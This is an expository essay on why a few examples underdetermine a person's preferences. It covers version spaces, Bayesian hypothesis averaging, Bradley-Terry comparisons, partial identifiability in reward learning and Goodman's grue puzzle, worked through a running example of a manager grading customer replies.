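# Ambiguity in preferences inferred from a few examples, and the questions that resolve it

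## What a few examples leave undecided

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from evidence of what they like. The evidence is usually examples, such as a film rated five stars, an email in the spam folder, or two drafts with a tick beside the better one. The learner, which may be a program or another person, then has to apply what it has learned to cases that nobody has judged. Recommender systems and robots that copy demonstrations both work this way. Developers of large language models do the same on a large scale when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a model on people's judgements of its answers.

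A few examples of what a person likes nearly always fit several accounts of their taste, and those accounts lead to different predictions about new cases. This is usually called underdetermination. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, give the example of a reader who enjoys articles about tennis. The reader may follow the professional circuit or want to improve their serve, and a few tennis articles would not show whether they would also like satire about tennis. A learner can guess the reader's preferences or ask about them.

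### A manager and two replies

Suppose a company wants software to sort draft replies to customers into good and bad, as its manager would. Each reply has four yes/no features: it is short or long, apologetic or not, plain or ornate, and with or without a refund offer. That makes 16 possible replies, of which the manager has judged two. She marked a short, plain reply with an apology but no refund as good, and a long, plain reply with no apology or refund as bad. Each reply she has judged is an exemplar.

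A candidate rule is a possible account of what she prefers that determines whether each reply is good. Assume for now that her rule is a list of required features, so that a reply is good if it has every feature on the list. Each of the four features is either on the list or off it, which gives 16 candidate rules, from the empty list (every reply is good) to the list of all four.

The good reply offered no refund, so her list can't require one, which rules out eight lists. The bad reply used plain words, so it would have passed the empty list and the list containing only "plain words", which rules out those two as well. Six lists remain, and the table shows whether three further replies, all without a refund, pass each of them.

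| Required features | Short, plain, no apology | Long, plain, apologetic | Short, ornate, apologetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | good | bad | good |
| apologises | bad | good | good |
| short, apologises | bad | bad | good |
| short, plain | good | bad | bad |
| apologises, plain | bad | good | bad |
| short, apologises, plain | bad | bad | bad |

The short, plain reply with no apology passes two of the six rules and fails four. An item like this, which passes some surviving rules and fails others, is a disambiguating case. Only four of the 14 replies the manager has not seen pass all six rules or fail all six, so the other ten are disambiguating cases. Every rule that survives her two marks requires shortness, an apology, or both. But the two replies she marked differed in both features, so her marks cannot show whether she requires one, the other, or both.

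The version space is the set of candidate rules that agree with every example so far. The idea comes from Mitchell (1977). *Version Spaces* presented a procedure for learning rules from positive and negative examples. The procedure keeps all the rules that fit, removes those that conflict with each new example, and never has to backtrack. Mitchell discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The version space records the alternatives that a program would lose if it stored only its single best guess.

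### The count depends on the rules under consideration

The number six depends on the learner's hypothesis space (the set of all candidate rules it can consider) and is not a fact about the manager.

If a rule can forbid features as well as require them, each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rules. Twelve of them fit the two marks: the six lists in the table and a copy of each that also forbids a refund. A reply that is short, apologetic and plain and offers a refund passes all six original rules but fails all six copies. The manager's marks are the same in both cases, so the original rules agreed only because none of them could forbid anything. Software that considered only those rules would approve such replies without flagging any uncertainty.

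In the extreme case, any labelling of the 16 replies counts as a rule, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. The two marks fix two of the labels and leave 14 free, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules fit the marks. For each unmarked reply, exactly half of these rules give the label "good" and half give "bad", so the learner has no guidance on any reply beyond the two already marked.

Murphy's *Bayesian concept learning* (2006) states that nobody can generalise from a finite set of data without a constrained hypothesis space. The standard illustration is the Number Game, in which players see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and judge which others belong. If they see only 16, the concept might be even numbers, square numbers or powers of two. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) adds "97 and 16" and "odds but also 16", which fit just as well.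 Murphy describes a well-known model of how people play that considers 5,090 concepts, of which 40 are arithmetical and 5,050 are intervals, one for every unbroken range of whole numbers from 1 to 100. The model does not include unusual combinations such as "97 and 16".

But leaving rules out can exclude the correct one. Suppose the manager accepts any reply that is short or apologetic. Both of her marks fit that rule, but it can't be expressed as a list of required features, and it isn't among the 81 rules that add prohibitions. All six surviving rules are then wrong, and the two examples provide no evidence of this.

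### Uncertainty about the rule, and what resembles it

Task ambiguity is uncertainty about which rule the person means. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) say that it arises when more than one task is consistent with the instructions or labelled examples, and they introduce the benchmark AmbiBench to measure it in language models. They distinguish it from an unclear input, such as the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone" when the task is to determine whom "her" refers to. Everyone understands that task, but the sentence lacks the fact needed to answer it. A witness to the scene could supply that fact, but even a long conversation with the person who set the task would not help.

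In practice, it can be hard to tell whether the missing information lies in the item or in the person. Suppose the software has already learned that the manager requires an apology, and a draft contains the sentence "We are sorry you feel that way." If she has a standing view about such sentences, the uncertainty is about her rule. The feature "apologises" was too coarse to distinguish between two possible rules, and a single ruling from her would settle every draft of the same kind. If instead the opening of the draft is illegible, her views don't help, and somebody has to find a better copy.

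Mistaken judgements are a separate problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same chatbot answer more than once in PRISM, a dataset used in RLHF research. One person scored an answer 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another, although the answer only repeated the user's question word for word. This person probably did not read the answer carefully when they scored it 47.

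A slip like this can eliminate the true rule from a version space. Suppose the manager's rule is "apologises" and, in a hurry, she marks the short, plain reply with no apology as good. Elimination now leaves only "short" and "short, plain". If she then correctly marks the long, plain reply that does apologise as good, no rule survives. An empty version space shows that something is wrong, but not whether a mark was mistaken or her rule was never in the hypothesis space.

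The evidence mostly suggests that people who disagree about the same item have different preferences or read the request differently, rather than that someone has slipped. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people, called annotators, compared the same pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified request, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24% of cases respectively. One request read "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer described itself in the first person as a server, and the other displayed a database prompt and waited for a command. Annotators who disagreed over that pair may each have been carefully applying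 a sensible rule. The percentages for causes are approximate, since the researchers sorted the causes by hand and agreed with one another only moderately, but errors were much less common than the other causes combined. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. It also distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot.

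Some people have no settled preference. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a routine greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, a term from survey research for an answer with no opinion behind it. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Their example is a chatbot's neutral answer to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model, which the same annotator rated at 87 and at 54. Neutrality can seem balanced on one day and evasive on another, and the annotator had a reason for each rating at the time.

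They found 44 cases in which someone gave an identical exchange ratings at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures such as careless reading, and one as a real but unformed preference. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases. The classification also depends on the researchers' own view of which exchanges offer anything to have a preference about, so a reader who thinks greetings can be better or worse would classify some cases differently.

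Having an annotator rate the same item again helps tell these situations apart. A careless annotator will probably correct the slip, while someone with no preference is likely to give yet another number. Repeated ratings don't reveal task ambiguity, however. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will rate consistently, and a learner who takes it to mean "kind" will still misread the ratings. That annotator is following a rule the learner could find, but the one who gave "Hello" three different scores may not be following any. If so, a procedure that narrowed the candidates down to one would attribute to that person a preference they don't have.

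### Weighing the rules

The version space contains the rules that remain and gives no indication of how much to trust each of them. It also breaks at the first slip. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, repairs both faults. Applied to candidate rules it reads:

P(rule | marks) = P(marks | rule) × P(rule) ÷ P(marks)

P(rule) is the prior, the probability the learner assigns to the rule before seeing any marks. P(marks | rule) is the likelihood, the probability that the person would have made these marks if the rule were hers. P(marks) is the sum of likelihood times prior over every rule in the hypothesis space, and dividing by it makes the probabilities of all the rules add up to 1. The result, P(rule | marks), is the posterior.

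Each of the 16 lists of required features has a prior of 1/16. If the manager makes no mistakes and marks whichever replies happen to arrive, the likelihood is 1 for a rule that fits both marks and 0 for any other. Six rules fit, so each has a posterior of 1/6. To predict her verdict on a new reply, the learner adds up the posteriors of the rules that the reply passes. The short, plain reply with no apology passes two of the six, "short" and "short, plain", so the chance that she would call it good is 2/6, or one third. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), which compares people and language models on the Number Game, uses the same calculation under the name hypothesis averaging.

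Suppose instead that the learner initially considers "apologises" alone three times as likely as any other list. After the same two marks, its posterior is 3/8, the other five survivors have 1/8 each, and the chance for the short, plain reply falls to one quarter. The odds between "apologises" and each surviving rival are still three to one, because marks that are equally likely under two rules cannot change the odds between them. Any difference between the posteriors of two such rules therefore comes from the prior.

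Background knowledge enters through the prior. Murphy gives the example of the numbers 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. Someone who expects an arithmetical rule would think 400 a more probable further member than 1183, while someone told that the numbers are healthy cholesterol levels would think the opposite.

To allow for slips, suppose one mark in ten is wrong, at random, and return to equal priors. Each of the six rules that fit both marks has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each of the other ten conflicts with exactly one mark, so its likelihood is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The posteriors are 9/64 for each of the six and 1/64 for each of the ten. No rule drops to zero, so a single error can't eliminate the true rule. In the earlier example, a hurried mark and a correct one emptied the version space. Here the same two marks leave the true rule, "apologises", with a posterior of about 16%, the same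 as five other lists, and later marks can still raise it.

### Choices between pairs

People often find it easier to compare two items than to score one, so an exemplar may also be a pair with the preferred member marked. The usual way to connect such choices to an underlying preference is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every item has a score, r, and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

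P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%. Chess ratings similarly convert a gap in points into a chance of winning.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the model to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Their one change was to assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because raters still make mistakes when the better clip is obvious. The predicted probability of either choice therefore never rises above 95%, however large the difference in scores.

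Comparisons inherently leave some things undecided. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons determine scores only up to a constant. Adding 10 to every score leaves every difference the same, so it affects no choice between replies. A more serious ambiguity appears when the score is a sum of weights, one for each feature a reply has. If the manager's two replies are presented as a pair, with the good one preferred, the difference in their scores is the weight on shortness plus the weight on apology. The weight on plain words cancels because both replies use them, and the weight on refunds doesn't enter because neither reply offers one. Weights of 2 and 0 predict her choice with a probability of 88%, and so do 0 and 2, or 5 and −3, even though the last pair would mean she dislikes apologies.

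*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes the same gap in robots that learn from demonstrations. Its model gives each feature of a task a number for how reliably the person's behaviour reflects their preference about it. When that number is close to zero, the demonstrations are equally likely whatever weight the feature has, so the robot learns nothing about that preference. This can happen because the person was pursuing several aims at once or had no chance to show the preference in the training room.

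The model can also be wrong about the person. If the manager tends to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce her choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases the standard training method recovers the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, on average over the pairs in the data, with frequent pairs counting for more. A different selection of pairs can therefore produce different scores even if the person's preferences have not changed.

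A prediction of 50% is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that one manager finds two replies equally good, that she has no view, or that two managers firmly hold opposite rules. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, which in this model is a lead of about 1.1. They object that this kind of model cannot distinguish such a person from one who has no preference. When the preferences come from a group of annotators, a model can instead be too confident. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models, which predict the score people would give an answer, and found that they favoured one answer about as decisively when the annotators had split as when they had agreed.

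### Preferences without words

If the manager can write "always apologise, and nothing else matters", that one sentence narrows the 16 rules to one, and does the same for the 81 and the 65,536. When a sentence like that is available, it is much more useful than two marked replies.

People often cannot fully describe what they want in writing. Li and colleagues point out that people lack perfect introspection, that some preferences are hard to express in language, and that a written description has to anticipate awkward cases its writer may never have considered. A manager may know at once that a reply sounds cold without being able to say why. Sometimes people cannot even demonstrate what they want. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks in which a person can recognise the right behaviour but not demonstrate it. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about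 an hour of human time, though they saw no obvious way to write a formula that would reward one. Judgements alone can evidently convey a preference that nobody has put into words, but the paper's main experiments used several hundred to several thousand comparisons for each task, far more than a person provides with five examples.

With so few judgements and no written statement of the manager's preference to check them against, neither she nor the software sees that more than one rule fits. Her marks are as consistent with the rule the software inferred as with her own. She discovers the error when the two rules give different results for a new case and she objects to the software's result, but by then a customer may have read it.

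Her silence may also mean that she has a steady preference she cannot describe, or that she has none and is deciding anew with each reply. Showing her some of the same replies a few weeks later, after she has forgotten her marks, would help distinguish these cases.

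## Why more examples do not always settle it

After the manager has marked two replies, six lists of required features still fit her judgements. If she marked all 16, only one list would still fit, because any two lists disagree about at least one reply. This kind of ambiguity shrinks with more examples.

But if two rules give the same result for every item the manager will ever see, no amount of marking will distinguish them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study this problem for reward functions, which assign a score to each outcome. A reward function is partially identifiable if other reward functions would fit the data equally well, even if the data were infinite.

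### Features that travel together

Suppose the drafts come from a template that makes each one either short and apologetic or long and unapologetic. Their other features still vary, so the manager's mark on an ornate, short, apologetic draft without a refund shows whether the manager requires plain words. That reduces the six lists to three, which require shortness, an apology, or both. All three predict the same mark for every draft the template can produce, so no further marks will separate them.

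Features are rarely tied together so completely. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, work out how often a comparison can separate two features that are merely correlated. Suppose a person wants chatbot answers to be truthful and to follow instructions, and always picks the answer with the higher weighted sum of the two. If one answer is better on both counts, the person picks it whatever the weights are. The choice reveals something about the weights only when one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. If the differences between answers are normally distributed, and the differences in the two features have correlation r, the share of pairs that conflict in this way is:

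1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

This is 50% when the features are unrelated, about 14% at r = 0.9, and zero at r = 1. At r = 0.9, someone who makes five comparisons has a 46% chance of meeting no conflicting pair at all. (If choices are noisy, the other pairs carry some information too, because the weights affect how often the better answer wins, but it takes many choices to measure such frequencies.)

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored chatbot answers. They defined the true preference as a weighted score, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following. They trained reward models on sets of 15,000 comparisons that differed in how strongly the two features were correlated. The training data included the answers and the choices but not the feature scores. The table shows how often the models predicted the preferred answer in new pairs,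 alongside the share of conflicting pairs calculated from the formula.

| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs, by the formula | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs were harder even for the model trained on uncorrelated features, so correlation explains only part of the gap between the last two columns. But as the correlation rose, accuracy fell by almost seven points on conflicting pairs and by less than two on similar pairs. A developer who tested only on similar pairs would hardly notice the problem. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

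As long as the correlation is below 1, more data will eventually separate the features. Creating the missing cases is quicker, for example by showing the manager the same reply with and without its apology. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting such controlled pairs instead of relying on whatever users happen to produce.

A feature can also correlate with who is judging. In another experiment, some judgements were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, and each aim was paired with its own type of prompt. When this pairing held for every training example, accuracy on the opposite pairings was just under 55%, barely better than guessing.

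### What comparisons and demonstrations leave open

Some ambiguity remains even when the items cover every combination of features. Adding the same amount to every Bradley-Terry score changes no choice, and the amount can even differ from one prompt to the next. People usually compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, x, so any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt cancels:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

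A learner could add 50 to the score of every reply about a late parcel, subtract 50 from the score of every reply about a bill, and still predict all the manager's choices equally well. Her comparisons can rank the replies to one customer, but they can't show whether the best one is good enough to send. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that the scores become unique once the score of one reference answer is known. The manager could provide these reference scores by scoring one reply to each customer.

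Comparisons leave more open if the model also has to learn how much people disagree. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models that give each answer a mean score, m, and a spread, s, instead of a single number. With normally distributed scores, the chance of preferring A to B is:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) ÷ √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability. Multiplying every mean and every spread by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. Fang and colleagues conclude that comparisons alone cannot determine both the means and the spreads. A small difference in quality with little disagreement produces the same choices as a large difference with a lot of disagreement.

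They prove that two anchor questions about single answers solve the problem. Suppose judges say whether a reply is at least acceptable (a score of 0 or more) and whether it is excellent (2 or more). If 84% call it acceptable and 16% call it excellent, the normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The two shares determine the distribution because it has only two unknowns, its mean and its standard deviation. A single yes or no from one manager would not be enough to estimate the shares. In their tests on real preference data, the anchor labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the results do not show how consistently people would apply such thresholds.

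Allowing more kinds of answer can introduce new ambiguities. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people call two options incomparable when each is better in a different respect. Their model gives each option a score for each objective, such as speed and warmth. Its predictions depend only on the sum of the differences between the two options' scores and on how far apart those differences are, so swapping the speed and warmth scores doesn't change the predictions. The answers can therefore show that two objectives conflict without showing which is speed and which is warmth.

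Demonstrations can also leave preferences ambiguous. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from someone's behaviour, usually by assuming that the behaviour is optimal or close to it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified the central difficulty, that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A constant reward is the extreme case, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore favoured rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the constant reward, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the researchers, not the demonstrations.

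There are less trivial examples. Suppose a delivery robot gains five points whenever it enters a corridor and loses five whenever it leaves. On any trip that passes through the corridor, the points cancel, so they don't affect which route is best. Skalse and colleagues show that adjustments like this, called potential shaping, leave behaviour unchanged under several standard models of how people choose, including models in which they make random errors. (If later rewards count for less, the points have to be adjusted to match.)

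They also find that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. If the manager always chose the better reply, her choices would show only the order of the replies. If she makes more mistakes when two replies are close in quality, how often she makes them also shows how far apart the replies are. This works only with unlimited data and an exact model of how she makes mistakes.

### Preferences or mistakes

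A learner that doesn't know how someone makes mistakes may be unable to infer their preferences even from a complete record of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation, so further examples would add nothing.

1. Behaviour results from what a person wants together with how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann represent the way of choosing as a planner, which takes a reward function and returns an action for every situation.
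2. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is right. There is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no preferences.
3. The observer might then choose the simplest pair of planner and reward, meaning the pair with the shortest description as a computer program. Since every pair that fits can generate the behaviour, none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
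4. Some absurd pairs are almost that simple. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. In another, the person's only wish at each moment is to do whatever they are doing.
5. A sensible pair is more complex, because it has to specify when the person errs and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of their preferences would have to explain why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

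Choosing the simplest pair would therefore give an absurd account of the person. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that reversing both the preferences and the planner produces the same behaviour at about the same complexity. The manager may want polite replies and be good at recognising them, or want rude replies and be reliably wrong about which ones are rude. The calculation with slips has the same problem. If her rule is "apologises" and one mark in ten is wrong, every possible set of marks has exactly the same probability as if her rule were "does not apologise" and nine in ten were wrong.

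The fifth step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple method for separating preferences from biases. Someone could still find one, but even then simplicity would not distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite, because the reversal doesn't depend on this step.

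One objection is that simplicity depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to express the correct pair in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to reasonable languages, in which operations such as reversing a reward take only a short program. "Reasonable" has no agreed definition, but a language that made the correct pair short would need to have the answer built in. Armstrong and Mindermann also find that the absurd pairs still score well on measures of simplicity that include running time.

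Another approach is to examine how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and believe, based on her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning is different. If she were a program with clearly and accurately labelled variables, we could find her motive by reading the code, but human brains don't have such labels.

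The most practical reply is that people understand one another's preferences every day, and psychologists have learned a lot about human error. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share normative assumptions that they could not have derived from behaviour alone. These are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Psychologists rely on them too. They call the effect of social security numbers on what people will pay for chocolate a bias because they assume that nobody wants that effect. This answer seems right, but it also makes the problem less alarming. Assuming that the manager is more often right than wrong about simple replies is enough to exclude the reversed account, and few people would dispute that assumption. It's harder to tell whether she prefers short replies or only likes them because she reads them at the end of a long day.

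*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models a choice as depending on the real difference in value, how much attention the person pays to that difference, and default habits such as favouring the first option. Comparisons alone can't separate these influences, so an even split between two replies may also mean that one contains a serious error readers rarely notice.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose reply A is better than reply B, which is better than reply C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because C's faults are obvious only when C is shown beside B. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A. B's large lead over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

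Xing suggests recording response time as well as the choice. In an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time therefore gave some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none. The bar task had a correct answer, but a choice between customer replies may not, so a slow response from the manager would be harder to interpret.

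### When the remaining ambiguity does no harm

A learner doesn't need to find out which rule is correct if all the rules that fit the examples recommend the same action. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by asking whether every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Adding 50 points to the score of every reply about a late parcel is harmless if the software only has to choose the best reply for each customer, but it matters if the software also has to decide which customers need a person's attention.

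This reply doesn't help with the reversed preferences in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the best action under one account is the worst under the other. It can also fail for more ordinary ambiguities when the situation changes.

Suppose the manager either phones or emails upset customers. Half her calls end with thanks and half with a complaint. Her past choices show that, on a scale from 0 to 10, a call is worth 5 to her on average and an email is worth 4. She may value thanks at 10 and complaints at 0, or the other way round, because complaints tell her what to fix. Any pair of values that averages 5 fits her choices, and phoning is the better choice under every such pair.

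Now the company uses the same software in another office, where 90% of calls end with thanks. If she values thanks at 10, a call there is worth 9 and the software should phone. If she values complaints at 10, a call there is worth 1 and the software should email. More observations from the first office would not have shown which of the two she values.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It applies when the reward depends on how an action turns out, but the data show only the average reward of each action. In that case, a reward function that fits perfectly in one environment can assign any average reward to actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in another.

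Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a way to act when the reward functions that fit the evidence, which they call the feasible set, disagree. They calculate how much each possible action could lose under every reward function in the set, then choose the action whose greatest possible loss is smallest. Most existing methods instead pick one reward function from the set arbitrarily and treat it as correct.

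In the second office, phoning loses at most 3 points, if a call is worth 1 and an email 4. Emailing could lose 5, if a call is worth 9. If the software has to choose, it should phone. The worst-case loss of 3 measures how uninformative the evidence is for this decision. If that is too much to risk, the software needs more evidence.

This method needs no prior, but it gives a far-fetched reward function as much influence as a plausible one. If the company knew that few managers enjoy complaints, it could reasonably treat the loss of 3 as unlikely. But someone would have to supply that knowledge, because it can't be inferred from the manager's choices in the first office.

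Different evidence can also shrink the feasible set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators and no perfect one, and cites earlier work in which adding imperfect demonstrations reduced the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data always helps if each can rule out reward functions that the other cannot. They find that most sources from the same environment leave similar ambiguities, so observing the person in a different environment may be more useful. If the manager's choices in the second office showed that a call there was worth 8 to her, the only values that fit both offices would be 8.75 for thanks and 1.25 for a complaint.

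## How a learner picks one rule among those that fit

Six lists of required features fit the manager's two marks, and the software still has to predict how she will mark the next reply. To do that, it needs a reason to prefer some of these lists over others, which the marks alone cannot provide.

1. A mark settles the label of the reply the manager judged. By itself, it settles nothing else.
2. Suppose again that any labelling counts as a rule, and take a reply she has not judged. Every rule that fits her marks has a twin that gives this reply the opposite label and agrees about all the others. The twin fits her marks too.
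3. The surviving rules therefore fall into pairs, and exactly one rule in each pair accepts the reply.
4. A learner that goes by fit alone has no grounds for giving one twin more weight than the other.
5. It must therefore put the chance that she accepts the reply at 50%, the same as before she marked anything.

More marks don't change this. Even if 15 marks all agree with the rule "apologises", they leave two possible labellings, one that accepts the sixteenth reply and one that rejects it.

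To avoid this conclusion, the learner has to rule out some labellings or weight the twins unequally. Either choice is an inductive bias. Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their consistency with the examples. Gordon and DesJardins build on this definition by separating representational bias, which concerns the rules a learner can express, from procedural bias, which concerns how it searches and chooses among them. Considering only lists of required features is a strong representational bias. With it, "apologises" is the only rule that fits the same 15 marks, and that rule determines the mark for the sixteenth reply.

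Giving all labellings equal weight is not neutral either, because it amounts to assuming that the manager tosses a coin for each reply. That is implausible for a real manager.

### Simplicity depends on the vocabulary

An obvious way to break ties is to prefer the simpler rule. "Apologises" is shorter than "apologises, except in the sixteenth reply", but a rule's length depends on the words available to state it.

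The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented word, "grue", in a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains in detail. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every green emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two rules predict different colours for the first emerald examined after the date.

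Rudolf Carnap's approach suggests that "grue" is unsuitable for predictions because its definition mentions a particular time. Goodman answered that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on the language one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise", which mentions a time. Armstrong and Mindermann faced a similar difficulty when they limited their claim about simplicity to "reasonable" programming languages.

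The same puzzle arises with the manager's replies. Say a reply is "shong" if it is short and offers no refund, or long and offers one, and "lort" otherwise. Neither of the replies she marked offered a refund, so the good one is both short and shong, and the bad one is both long and lort. If the software records whether a reply is shong instead of whether it is short, and still considers only lists of required features, six lists still fit her marks. But a short, plain, apologetic reply with a refund, which passed all six of the original lists, is lort, so it passes only two of the new ones, "apologises" and "apologises, plain". With equal weights, the predicted chance that she accepts it falls from 100% to one in three, although her marks are the same. The choice of the four features therefore partly determines how the software generalises.

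Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it in far more of their past predictions. When two hypotheses have equally good records, he prefers the one with the better entrenched words. This describes what people do, but it doesn't explain why the colour of emeralds should match human habits of speech. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) also discusses the reply that "grue" doesn't pick out a natural property. Green things resemble one another in colour, while a green emerald examined today and a blue one dug up next century do not. But it is hard to say which resemblances count without relying on the disputed vocabulary.

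Entrenchment is a better answer for preferences than for emeralds. The manager shares a language with the software's designers, and people learn and discuss their preferences in words like "short". She is therefore more likely to want "short" replies than "shong" ones, but this isn't certain. She may want brief replies except when the company offers a refund, and a full explanation then, in which case "shong" describes her preference exactly.

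### Where the examples came from

The learner can also use information about how the examples were chosen. So far, the software has assumed that the manager marks whichever replies arrive. Suppose instead that someone asks her for an example of a good reply, and she picks one at random from all those she would accept. If her rule accepts n replies, she picks each with probability 1/n.

A list with one required feature accepts eight of the 16 replies, a list with two accepts four, and a list with three accepts two. The table starts with equal priors for the six surviving lists and shows what happens when she offers a short, plain, apologetic reply once, and when all three of her examples are of that kind. (She may pick the same reply more than once.)

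| Length of list | Replies accepted | Likelihood of one example | Posterior of each list after one | Posterior of each list after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature (two lists) | 8 | 1/8 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Two features (three lists) | 4 | 1/4 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Three features (one list) | 2 | 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

The six likelihoods for one example add up to 2 × 1/8 + 3 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 1.5, so the longest list has a posterior of 0.5/1.5, or one third. For three examples, each likelihood is cubed. The total is then 90/512, and the longest list contributes 64/512, so its posterior rises to 64/90, or about 0.71.

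Under the size principle, among rules that fit the examples, those that accept fewer items become more probable, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. If the manager required only an apology, three random picks from her good replies would all be short and plain only once in 64 times. Under the longest list, that result is expected.

The effect disappears if the replies she sees are chosen without regard to her rule. Each of the 16 replies then has a 1/16 chance of appearing, whichever list is hers, and she only marks the one she is shown. The factor of 1/16 cancels out of Bayes' rule, so each of the six lists keeps its probability of 1/6 after one example or three. Psychologists call this weak sampling, and they call drawing examples at random from the accepted items strong sampling.

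Under strong sampling, the chance that she accepts a short, plain reply with no apology falls from one third to one quarter after one example and to one tenth after three, but under weak sampling it stays at one third.

### What people do in the number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum used the number game to test whether people generalise this way. He told eight people that a computer program accepted certain numbers, showed them randomly chosen examples, and asked how likely the program was to accept each of 30 other numbers.

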